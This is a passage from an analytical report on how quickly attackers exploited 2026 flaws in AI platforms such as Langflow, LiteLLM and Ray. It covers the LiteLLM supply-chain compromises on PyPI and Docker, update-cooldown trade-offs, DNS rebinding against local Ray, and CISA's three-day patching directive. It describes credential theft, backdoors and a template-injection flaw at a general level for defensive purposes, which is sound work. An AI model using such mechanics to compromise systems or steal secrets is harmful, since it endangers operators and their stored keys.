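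The review step also makes Sysdig's 20-hour figure uncertain. GitHub's record for CVE-2026-33017 gives the same time for publication and review, 20:05:05 on 17 March. Segal and colleagues explain that this is normal for advisories that start in a project's repository, because they enter the central database when they are reviewed. The record therefore does not show when Langflow first posted its notice. Wiz's *CVE-2026-33017* dates the advisory to 16 March but gives no time. If that date is right, the first observed attack came between 40 and 64 hours after the flaw became public. The date may be wrong, so "within three days" is the safer description, and most operators take longer than that to patch.

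Whichever date is used, GitHub reviewed the Langflow advisory within two days and before the first recorded attack, so Dependabot alerts could have arrived in time. If the wait had been typical of September, the alerts would have come more than five weeks after the attacks began.

Other warnings took longer to appear:

| Warning | Date | Time since GitHub's entry |
|---|---|---|
| NVD record | 20 March | 57 hours |
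| Belgian warning | 23 March | 6 days |
| CISA catalogue | 25 March | 8 days |
| Rapid7 database entry | 9 April | 23 days |

Anyone who relied on NVD would have learned of the flaw about 37 hours after the first recorded attack. One of the scanner's requests on 18 March contained the CVE number before the official record was available. The number was in GitHub's entry.

A prompt alert was useful only if its version range was right. Until it was corrected on 26 March, GitHub's entry listed affected versions only up to 1.8.1, so a project that had moved to 1.8.2 would have received no Dependabot alert. Rapid7 (2026) advises users to upgrade "to the latest version", but the latest stable version of Langflow was still a 1.8 release when Rapid7 added its entry on 9 April.

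## March to December 2026: LiteLLM and the risk of updating too quickly

While Langflow's operators waited for a fixed version, some LiteLLM users installed a new release that stole their credentials. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package on PyPI. Systems that always installed the newest version could receive them within minutes. A third malicious version followed in October.

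### Why a gateway holds so many keys

LiteLLM is a gateway server between an organisation's internal programs and the model providers they use. The programs send all their requests to LiteLLM in one format, and it forwards each request to the right provider. Without a gateway, each program would need a key for every provider it uses. The organisation instead stores the providers' keys in LiteLLM and gives each team a virtual key, which works only on the gateway and can have a spending limit.

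A gateway keeps the real keys out of individual programs but puts them all in one place. It may also hold its own master key, the records of all virtual keys and its database login details (Microsoft, 2026). An attacker who takes over the server can read every prompt and response that passes through it (The Hacker News, 2026).

Operators can run the gateway from a Docker image. Programmers can also include the LiteLLM package in their own software, sometimes unknowingly, because another package they use depends on it. The March attack affected the package.

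### How the attackers could publish

LiteLLM's *Security Update: Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated build system. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March and attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how a compromised scanner, Trivy, could do so much damage. LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a known version, so it ran the compromised one. All build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries. Trivy could read all of these credentials, though it needed none of them.

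The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI without changing the source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed the public code before updating would have found nothing wrong.

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, had its harmful code in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even to run an unrelated program. The code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines. It then encrypted this data and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

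A mistake in the added file exposed the attack. The file kept starting new copies of Python until the machine crashed, and researchers at FutureSearch found the cause at 11:48 UTC, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem with automated messages and used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned". The crash was the first warning, and Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that better-written malware would still have been stealing secrets unnoticed, though this is speculation.

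### Who received the malicious versions

LiteLLM reported that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the site. LiteLLM's figure would also mean the packages were gone before FutureSearch discovered the attack, 69 minutes after the first upload. Anyone who checked only a 40-minute window in their records could have missed an infection. LiteLLM's instructions are more cautious than its estimate, because they cover installations up to 16:00 UTC.

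PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The number of affected machines is unknown, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40 to 50% of all installations took whichever version was newest.

The malware did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its build specifies an exact version of each package. Users of LiteLLM's cloud service and anyone who had pinned an older version were also unaffected. Pinning kept the malware out in this case, though it can also keep a server on a vulnerable release, as some n8n operators knew.

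LiteLLM paused releases until 30 March, when it published version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt release system. According to LiteLLM's *Vulnerability Disclosures and Ongoing Hardening*, 1.83.0 also fixed several vulnerabilities, one of them critical. Users who had gone back to 1.82.6 to avoid the malware therefore had a reason to update again within a week.

### A seven-day wait against an attack on day one

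Automatic updates can help protect against attacks like those on Langflow, which began within about a day of GitHub's alert. But they also increase the risk from compromises like LiteLLM's, because a server that installs every release immediately will install malicious ones too. An update cooldown is a deliberate wait before installing a new release, so that others can discover malicious or broken versions first. The wait also gives attackers more time to exploit vulnerabilities that the new release fixes.

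Suppose a server checks for updates every hour. In one scenario, a project releases a fix and discloses the flaw on day 0, and attackers reach every unpatched server on day 1. In another, attackers publish a malicious release, and PyPI blocks it after two and a half hours.

| Update policy | Days open to the known flaw | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Install immediately | 0 | Installed |
| Wait seven days | 6 | Avoided |
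| Wait seven days, except for security fixes | 0 | Avoided, unless the tool treats it as a security fix |

A server that checks for updates once a day, at a random time, has about an 11% chance of installing a malicious release that is available for 152 of the day's 1,440 minutes. If a project has two such attacks a year, as LiteLLM did in 2026, and four emergency fixes, updating daily without a wait leads to an average of 0.21 malicious installations a year (2 × 0.106). A seven-day wait leaves the server open to known flaws for 24 days a year (4 × 6). If both kinds of break-in do equal damage, waiting is safer only if the chance of a break-in on each of those days is below about 0.9% (0.21 ÷ 24).

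A server on the public internet can easily exceed 0.9%. An attacker got into one of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys within eight days of it going online, although VulnCheck had made it easy to enter. A gateway that only staff can reach, or a programmer's laptop that uses the LiteLLM package without running a server, may well stay below 0.9%, so waiting makes more sense for these.

The exception for security fixes could remove most of the 24 days. Dependabot and a similar service, Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default, according to PyPI. With pip and uv, which install Python packages, the user has to override the cooldown manually.

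An automatic exception for security fixes works only if the update service can identify them. Dependabot does this using GitHub's reviewed advisories, and GitHub's reviews slowed sharply during 2026. At January's typical pace, Dependabot could have proposed the fix in the example before the attack. At May's pace, the server would have been open to attack for almost five days. At September's pace, the seven-day cooldown would have ended long before the exception applied.

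### The argument over cooldowns

The programmer William Woodruff made an influential case for cooldowns in November 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, summarised the argument that others usually spot a malicious release within hours, so the people most at risk are those who update on the day it appears. According to EarlyTerms' *Dependency Cooldowns*, Woodruff found that eight of ten recent attacks lasted less than a week. The sample is small and excludes malicious releases that nobody has noticed.

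Support for cooldowns grew after the LiteLLM attack. PyPI's report recommends them, with three days as its example. In late March, the security company Semgrep began introducing a one-week wait in its own code, and it lets its programmers make exceptions (Semgrep, *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, 2026). LiteLLM plans a cooldown for its dependencies. Such a wait might have kept the compromised Trivy out of its build system.

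Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that the method depends on other people getting hacked first. If everybody waited a week, nobody would be left to notice the problem. The March attack supports this, since FutureSearch found the malware only because it had crashed a machine. But waiting harms nobody if automated scanners find the malware, and they are sometimes faster than users. Heffner reports in *Patch fast let it bake* that the security company Socket flagged malicious versions of the JavaScript package axios within about six minutes of their publication on 31 March.

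Paterson would prefer a queue at the registry, the site that distributes the packages, so that users would not have to configure anything. A participant in the forum thread *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* imagines a similar holding area that only security scanners could see. Holding releases at the registry would protect everyone equally, but it would also delay urgent fixes unless the registry let them through. The registry would have to judge which releases were really security fixes.

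Attackers could also adapt by writing malware that stays inactive until the wait is over, as ActiveState, a software vendor, expects in *Beyond dependency cooldowns*. Such malware would not crash anyone's machine in the first week, but scanners could still find it in the package. ActiveState adds that a coding agent may install packages in ways that bypass the programmer's settings. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) agrees with Woodruff that cooldowns are easy but rejects the claim that they are highly effective.

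The best available figures concern how many projects use cooldowns. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a cooldown, most commonly seven days, and none of these had dropped it entirely. The projects evidently find the wait tolerable, but the study did not test whether it prevents break-ins.

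A shorter wait may be enough to avoid many attacks. Heffner cites a finding by the security company StepSecurity that most malicious releases are discovered within 24 hours. In the example, a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious release and still let the server install the fix just as the attacks began. But two of Woodruff's ten attacks lasted a week or more, so even a seven-day wait might not have stopped them.

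### The second compromise

On 21 October, attackers published malicious version 1.107.0 through LiteLLM's own release system. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026), who work for LiteLLM, reconstruct the break-in. In May, someone at the company had accidentally put the master key for an internal tool in a public code repository. Colleagues quickly removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a token with full control of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. From there the attacker also stole two engineers' tokens.

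A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish releases and backports more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have changed the rule anyway with the organisation owner's token, though that would have been easier to notice.

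The malicious version was on PyPI for about 1 hour and 45 minutes and in the Docker registries for about an hour longer. Operators of the Docker image had not been affected in March, but this time the image labels `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious version, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Checking the signature, a safeguard the company had introduced after March, would not have revealed the problem because LiteLLM's own system had signed the release.

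The malware copied the provider keys from the gateway's database and installed a backdoor. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's notice, reinstalling LiteLLM was not enough, so affected users had to delete the malicious files before installing the clean version 1.106.2. They also had to replace every secret the machine could reach.

A cooldown in pip or uv would have blocked the package, but those settings do not apply to Docker images. Operators of the image needed to specify an exact version in their configuration and wait before changing it.

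### Attacks on LiteLLM's own flaws

Attackers also exploited ordinary vulnerabilities in LiteLLM. CVE-2026-42271 is in a function that tests connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. To test a tool on the same machine, LiteLLM ran whatever command the user entered. It checked that the user had a valid key but not that the user was an administrator, so anyone with an ordinary team key could run commands on the server.

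A second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, removed the need for a key. It was in Starlette, a Python library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. Researchers at Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could use it to bypass the login and reach the test function, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns*. Fixing either flaw prevents this combined attack, but an operator who updated only Starlette would still let every key holder run commands.

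Microsoft investigated a break-in that fits this chain. It is confident that the attacker entered through the exposed gateway, and calls the evidence "consistent with" exploitation of the two flaws. The attacker's program read the gateway's environment variables, which contained provider keys, the master key and the database login. The attacker then used that login to copy the model settings and virtual keys from the database, installed a cryptocurrency miner and added a key to regain access to the machine later. Microsoft advises operators to protect a gateway like their most sensitive store of secrets and to keep provider keys in a separate secret manager, where a program that reads the environment variables would not find them.

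Attackers can get into some gateways without an exploit. Working for the cloud security company Wiz, Cohen and Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet and reported in *Off Guard* that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. Updating LiteLLM does not replace a default key that the operator left in place.

Cohen and Shriki also found CVE-2026-59822, which let strangers use the tools connected to a gateway. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0 in April, and Wiz's honeypots first recorded an attack ten weeks later, on 7 July, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. An operator with a seven-day cooldown would have installed the fix nine weeks before that first recorded attack.

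On 15 October, news sites warned of two flaws, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) passed on advice to patch immediately. The first flaw let users with a valid key change the gateway's configuration, but LiteLLM had already fixed it in March, in version 1.83.0. The warning was useful to operators who had not updated since then, but anyone who responded by switching on automatic updates risked receiving the malicious version six days later.

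VulnCheck added two more LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 November and another on 9 December, according to Torres (2026), in *3 flaws exploited*, a page on a site that tracks such listings:

| Flaw | Listed | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-136535 | 26 November | A logged-in user can run commands through the MCP settings |
| CVE-2026-37004 | 26 November | An attacker can insert instructions into a template that LiteLLM processes |
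| CVE-2026-145673 | 9 December | A logged-in user can make LiteLLM send its secrets to another server |

Like CVE-2026-42271, the first involves commands that LiteLLM starts for an MCP connection. VulnCheck based the listings on public reports of attacks, which Torres did not check independently. CISA had listed none of the three by 9 December.

### How backports make an emergency update smaller

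LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-145673 in seven release lines, from 1.88 to 1.94. An operator running 1.92.1 could install 1.92.2 instead of moving to a much newer line. The smaller update contains fewer unrelated changes, so operators have less to test and are less likely to break a working gateway. It is also less likely to alter the database, which makes it easier to roll back if something fails. Langflow's operators didn't have this choice in the spring, when only version 1.9.0 contained the fix they needed.

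Backports also let operators automate updates more selectively. An operator can set the package installer to accept new releases only within one line, such as 1.106. With that rule, the server would have received fixes for 1.106 but not the malicious 1.107.0. The rule does not replace a cooldown, because it would have failed in March, when the attackers numbered their versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. A cooldown delays backports like any other release unless the operator makes an exception.

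This convenience creates more work for the project, which has to build, test and approve a separate version for each of the seven lines. LiteLLM had loosened its approval rule in October partly to publish backports faster. Because of this work, projects have to stop supporting older lines at some point, and operators need to know which lines still receive fixes.

A disclosure on 6 December showed what can happen to those who stay behind. CVE-2026-145672 lets strangers read files on a LiteLLM server without logging in and has a CVSS score of 10.0. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), a site that tracks vulnerabilities, gives fixed versions for four lines:

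| Installed line | Fix for CVE-2026-145673 (login needed) | Fix for CVE-2026-145672 (no login needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 1.88.6 | 1.103.10 or a later fixed line |
| 1.94 | 1.94.3 | 1.103.10 or a later fixed line |
| 1.103 | Not affected | 1.103.10 |
| 1.106 | Not affected | 1.106.5 |

Operators who had chosen the small update to 1.88.6 were still vulnerable to the more dangerous flaw. To fix it, they had to move up 15 release lines during an emergency.

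## June 2026: the three-day patching deadline for US federal agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which orders US federal agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA had given agencies three weeks to fix the 2025 Langflow flaw and two weeks to fix the March 2026 one. The directive also sets deadlines for flaws with no recorded attacks, and it lets agencies leave the least dangerous flaws until the next upgrade. CISA invoked the directive for a Langflow flaw in July and a Ray flaw in August.

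### Whom the directive binds, and from when

A binding operational directive is a mandatory instruction to civilian executive branch agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Private companies and state governments need not follow it, though CISA encourages them to.

The directive covers systems that others run on an agency's behalf, but it binds contractors only if their contracts require them to comply, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. Agencies therefore have to review their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, brought its own new patching rules forward from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 to match the directive. Cloud providers that still don't follow those rules after 7 March 2027 will lose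 their certification.

The directive replaced BOD 19-02, a 2019 order on systems reachable from the internet, and BOD 22-01, the 2021 order that established CISA KEV. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the deadlines under BOD 22-01 as 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones, although CISA could allow longer, as it did for Langflow in 2025. The deadline for a flaw was the same wherever the software ran, so agencies had to patch a demonstration server on the internet and a test copy on a closed network by the same day. Agencies reported their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

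Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures, and 7 December 2026 is the date from which they must meet the new deadlines.

### Four questions instead of a score

The CVSS score has no influence on the new deadlines. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, considers this the largest change, because security teams usually start from the score. Under the directive, an agency needs the answers to four questions:

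1. Can untrusted people reach the server over a public network?
2. Is the flaw in CISA KEV?
3. Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting it?
4. Does the flaw give an attacker total control of the software, or reveal all the information on the system?

The agency answers the first question for each of its servers. CISA publishes answers to the other three. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a long-established centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, lists the deadline for all 16 combinations. They can be summarised by the number of "yes" answers:

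| "Yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| Only CISA KEV | 14 days |
| Only public exposure, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | The next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

If the flaw is in CISA's KEV catalog, gives an attacker total control and gets a "yes" on at least one other question, the agency must also check within the three days whether anyone has already broken in.

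Carpenter notes that these are calendar days, so the fix for a flaw listed on a Friday is due on Monday. The deadline also moves when an answer changes. Taking a server off the internet can extend it, and a new listing in CISA KEV can shorten it.

CISA prioritizes exposed servers because attackers who are already inside a network mostly use the tools they find there instead of exploiting flaws, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. But agencies must also patch an internal server within three days if attackers are exploiting the flaw, can automate the attack and can gain total control. The Langflow flaw of March 2026 probably meets these conditions, since someone was exploiting it with a scanner within a day.

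### How a web page could reach Ray on a developer's machine

Ray's CVE-2025-62593 shows how much the exposure question can matter. Many developers test programs by running Ray on their own computer, where it accepts connections from that computer and is not open to the internet. But a malicious web page can still send requests to Ray through the developer's browser, which runs on the same computer.

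Browsers normally prevent a page from communicating freely with a different site. An attacker can get around this with DNS rebinding, in which the page's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then, once the page has loaded, to an address on the developer's machine. Because the name is the same, the browser treats Ray as part of the same site and lets the page communicate with it.

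Ray's developers had tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any whose User-Agent, the label with which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla". However, a web page can change that label in Firefox and Safari. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that an attacker could run code on a developer's machine if the developer simply visited a malicious site or loaded a malicious advertisement. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw, which has a CVSS score of 9.4.

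A firewall does little to stop this attack, because the request comes from the developer's own browser. Anyscale had long argued that a firewall should keep outsiders away from Ray.

### The Ray flaw on a public and an internal server

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) reproduces two of CISA's assessments of this flaw: attackers cannot reliably automate the attack, but it gives them total control. The first makes sense, since somebody has to open the page.

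Suppose an agency runs an old version of Ray on a public server. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 17 August 2026. From then on, the answers are yes for exposure, yes for the catalogue, no for automation and yes for total control. The agency has three days and must check for a break-in. If the same version runs on an internal server, the exposure answer becomes no, and the agency has 14 days with no compulsory check. Before the listing, both deadlines would have been longer:

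| Where Ray runs | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Public server | 14 days | 3 days, with a check for compromise |
| Internal server or developer's computer | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

A developer's computer belongs in the lower row because nobody can reach its copy of Ray directly from a public network. The directive's definition of exposure covers connections from outside but does not cover attacks that arrive through a browser. As a result, the directive gives agencies the most time to patch developers' computers, even though these are the flaw's main targets.

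Tenable reads the rule more strictly. Its guide says that any flaw listed in CISA KEV that gives an attacker total control requires a fix and a check within three days, wherever the server is. CERT/CC's table contradicts this for an internal server when attackers cannot automate the attack. The table is the better source because it lists this case, but the stricter reading is safer for Ray on a developer's computer.

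### Nine months from disclosure to the Ray deadline

The CVE record for the Ray flaw appeared on 26 November 2025, according to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-62593* (2025), and the fix was available that month. VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited on 11 March 2026. CISA listed it 159 days later, on 17 August, and gave agencies until 20 August to patch it, according to *CISA Puts a Critical Ray AI Flaw on Its Must-Patch List* (2026). An agency could therefore have met the three-day deadline after running the vulnerable version for almost nine months.

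During part of that time, the official data gave little reason to hurry. Exploit Intel's record shows VulnCheck's March listing next to a CISA assessment that mentions only a proof of concept. The record also includes an EPSS score of 0.01%, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will use the flaw within 30 days.

The listings do not show how many attacks succeeded. The security company Bitsight examined attempts by a botnet called RondoDox and found that they probably failed, according to GajShield's *CISA adds one known exploited vulnerability to catalog*. The botnet's requests carried a label beginning with "Mozilla", and Ray blocks requests with such labels. Other attackers may have avoided this mistake.

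Three days is also a short time to patch software that an agency may not know it has. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* notes that Ray is often a Python package inside a larger AI project, so it often has no entry of its own in a software inventory. An agency may have to search developers' computers, containers and cloud systems before it can start patching.

Updating to Ray 2.52.0 fixed this vulnerability but did not turn on Ray's new login. An agency with a public dashboard could therefore meet the August deadline and still be exposed to the ShadowRay attacks, which used a weakness that CISA had not listed.

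### The July deadline for Langflow

CVE-2026-55255 lets a logged-in Langflow user run another user's workflow by entering its identifier. The workflow runs with its owner's stored credentials. The CVE record appeared on 23 June 2026, and Sysdig saw the first known attack two days later.

*Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who obtained workflow identifiers from the server itself and then made only two requests, trying to get a workflow to reveal its API keys. The same attacker put much more effort into CVE-2026-33017, the March flaw, which needs no login. On a server with a single user, CVE-2026-55255 gives an attacker nothing that the March flaw doesn't. Clark considers it dangerous mainly on shared servers that keep each customer's code separate, because there it lets one customer use another's workflows.

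The severity score was a poor guide to this. Clark gives it as 9.9, higher than the 9.3 for the March flaw. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* lists a score of 8.4 from GitHub. The two ratings differ only in attack complexity, which presumably depends on how hard the scorer thinks it is to obtain an identifier.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 7 July, 12 days after the attack Sysdig recorded, and set a deadline of 10 July. Under the catalogue entry, reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2026-55255*, agencies must judge each server's exposure themselves and follow the directive's deadlines, so the date is best read as the deadline for the most urgent case. If CISA derived it from the table, it must have decided that attackers could automate the attack or gain total control, because otherwise the deadline for a listed flaw on a public server is 14 days. If only one of these was true, the deadline for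 an internal server would also have been 14 days.

The July and August dates also came before 7 December, when the table's deadlines become compulsory. News reports presented these dates as orders, and the directive did require agencies to immediately set up a process for listed flaws. It is less clear how strictly the three-day limit bound agencies in the summer.

The fixed version listed in the CVE record also changed, from 1.9.2 to the correct 1.9.1. Anyone who had followed the original entry and installed 1.9.2 benefited, because 1.9.1 still contained CVE-2026-48519, the other critical flaw in Langflow's public workflows.

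### The check for compromise

The directive calls the check "forensic triage", a quick examination to decide whether an attacker has been on the machine. CISA's guidance recommends a timetable, which Inside Privacy summarises:

| Hours after the listing | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Find out whether the flaw requires a check, call in the response team and set up communications that don't use the affected systems |
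| 2–24 | Save evidence, starting with data in memory, and then patch |
| 6–24 | Begin isolating the affected systems |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, hidden programs, stolen data and movement to other machines |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps |

An agency that follows this timetable patches within one day, and needs the other two mainly for the investigation.

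Saving evidence before patching is particularly important for platforms that run in Docker, because an update can delete that evidence. Dify's operators faced this risk in December. The agency also has to isolate the server without alerting the intruder or destroying evidence, which is difficult for a team that may have learned about the server that morning.

It is uncertain how thorough the checks will be. In *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), IANS Research expects most of them to be searches for known traces, such as file names and addresses from earlier attacks. These searches are fast but can miss a new attacker. Finding nothing is also weaker evidence that a system is safe when a flaw has been open for months. For Ray, an agency would have to look back at least to March, and its logs may not go back that far.

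### Is three days realistic?

CISA's main argument is that attackers are getting faster, partly with the help of AI, while organisations are getting slower at patching. Its officials Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring cite Verizon's 2026 breach study, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA KEV in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes the passage.

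Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, most of which have no legal duty to follow the catalogue, so they cannot show how well federal agencies met the old deadlines. If the organisations fixed barely a quarter of the flaws, the median of 43 days presumably covers only those, and may understate how slowly they patch. Even so, moving from 43 days to three would be a very large change.

Butera responds that agencies can fix a few flaws faster if they are allowed to postpone many others. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Butera told reporters that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could manage the longer deadline, and that CISA could help them with the checks.

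The 1% figure is encouraging, but an agency with 200,000 open vulnerabilities across its machines would still have 2,000 in the urgent group. A count on one day also doesn't show how often new emergencies will arrive. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can keep up with them today.

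Langflow alone gives some support to that worry. By 27 August 2026, CISA's catalogue contained six Langflow flaws, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). Each new listing can require an agency with a public Langflow server to upgrade urgently, and to check for compromise if the flaw gives an attacker total control.

The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and says the guidance does not deal with flaws that have no patch. This second objection is only partly right, because an agency without a patch for a flaw in the catalogue can apply other protective measures or stop using the product, as the July entry for Langflow shows. But the directive also sets a three-day deadline for some flaws that are not in the catalogue and so have no such entry. In March, Langflow's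 operators waited four weeks for a stable fix. An agency in that position would have to decide quickly whether to take the server off the internet or shut it down.

Missing data could also cause delays. According to the directive, CISA publishes its three answers for every CVE. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage for automation and control at only 45.8%, which would leave agencies to assess the other flaws themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells such assessments, so it benefits if agencies find CISA's data inadequate. Carpenter, who also works for a vendor, identifies the same gap and adds that few scanning tools could apply the four questions when the directive came out.

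Some critics consider the deadline too long. The software vendor Action1 argues in *CISA BOD 26-04* that attackers may need less than 72 hours. The March attacks on Sysdig's Langflow decoys support this. Attackers began stealing credentials a week before CISA listed the flaw, so an agency that started its three days at the listing would have patched long after the first thefts.

A three-day deadline can be hard to meet for an agency that has to find its servers, get approval and test the update, and still be too slow for the fastest attacks. The directive may help AI platforms most by requiring agencies to know which of their servers are public. Agencies will then find forgotten demonstration copies, which take less time to remove than to patch.

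### Reporting duties for makers in the EU

CISA's directive puts the duty on the agencies that use software. Since 11 September 2026, the EU has put a different one on the makers. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, requires a manufacturer to report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product to the responsible national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer has three deadlines:

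- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available

The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. These duties apply to products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements, including the duty to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, begin on 11 December 2027. Until then, the Act requires a maker to report an exploited flaw quickly but not to fix it.

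The notice to users matters most to operators because the reports to authorities are not public. If the law had applied in June and Langflow's maker had learned of the new attack from Sysdig's post on 26 June, its early warning would have been due the next day, ten days before CISA listed the flaw.

The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A company that sells the platform it publishes, as n8n does, probably counts as a manufacturer even though anyone can read the code. Volunteers who share their work without earning money from it, like those who maintain the Kubernetes package for Dify, probably don't have to report.

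The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in the software's development, but authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act. Authorities also cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

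## Summer 2026: how soon attacks follow disclosure

CISA set its three-day deadline because it believed that attackers now act within days or even hours. The March attack on Langflow fits that belief, since it came 20 hours after GitHub published the advisory, but attackers took far longer to exploit several of Langflow's other flaws. By the end of August 2026, VulnCheck knew of attacks on 13 Langflow flaws, and some of these attacks began five months or more after disclosure.

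### How long attackers took

In August, Reiter and colleagues published a list of twelve exploited Langflow flaws, with the date on which each had entered VulnCheck's catalogue. CVE-2026-0768 became the thirteenth at the end of the month. Other sources give disclosure dates for eight of the thirteen:

| Flaw | Disclosed | First reported attack | Interval | Did a stable fix exist by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
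| CVE-2026-33017 | 16 or 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 20 to 64 hours | No |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 23 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 2 days | Probably (1.9.1) |
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 5 days | Yes (1.3.0) |
| CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 23 to 53 days | Yes |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 9 January 2026 | 14 February or 27 June 2026 | 36 or 169 days | Probably not |
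| CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | 11 August 2026 | 144 days | Yes (1.7.1) |
| CVE-2026-0769 | 9 January 2026 | 23 June 2026 | 165 days | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 232 days | Probably (1.10.1) |

Attacks on three of the eight flaws began within a week of disclosure. Attacks on the other five began between three weeks and almost eight months after disclosure. The median delay is between 30 and 45 days if the February date for CVE-2026-0770 is right, and between 84 and 99 days if the June date is. The median is unreliable with so few flaws, since this one disputed date can more than double it.

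An operator could not have used severity scores to predict which flaws attackers would use first. VulnCheck's list gives the three flaws attacked soonest scores of 9.3, 8.4 and 9.8, and the five attacked later scores between 8.7 and 9.8.

The remaining five flaws are harder to date. CVE-2024-37014 has a number from 2024, but VulnCheck did not list it until 1 August 2026, so attackers probably took more than a year and a half to exploit it. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-21445 on 9 April. Its number is from 2026, so it had probably been public for 14 weeks at most. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-55450 on 9 August. Its number is close to that of a flaw published in late June, so it was probably also fairly new.

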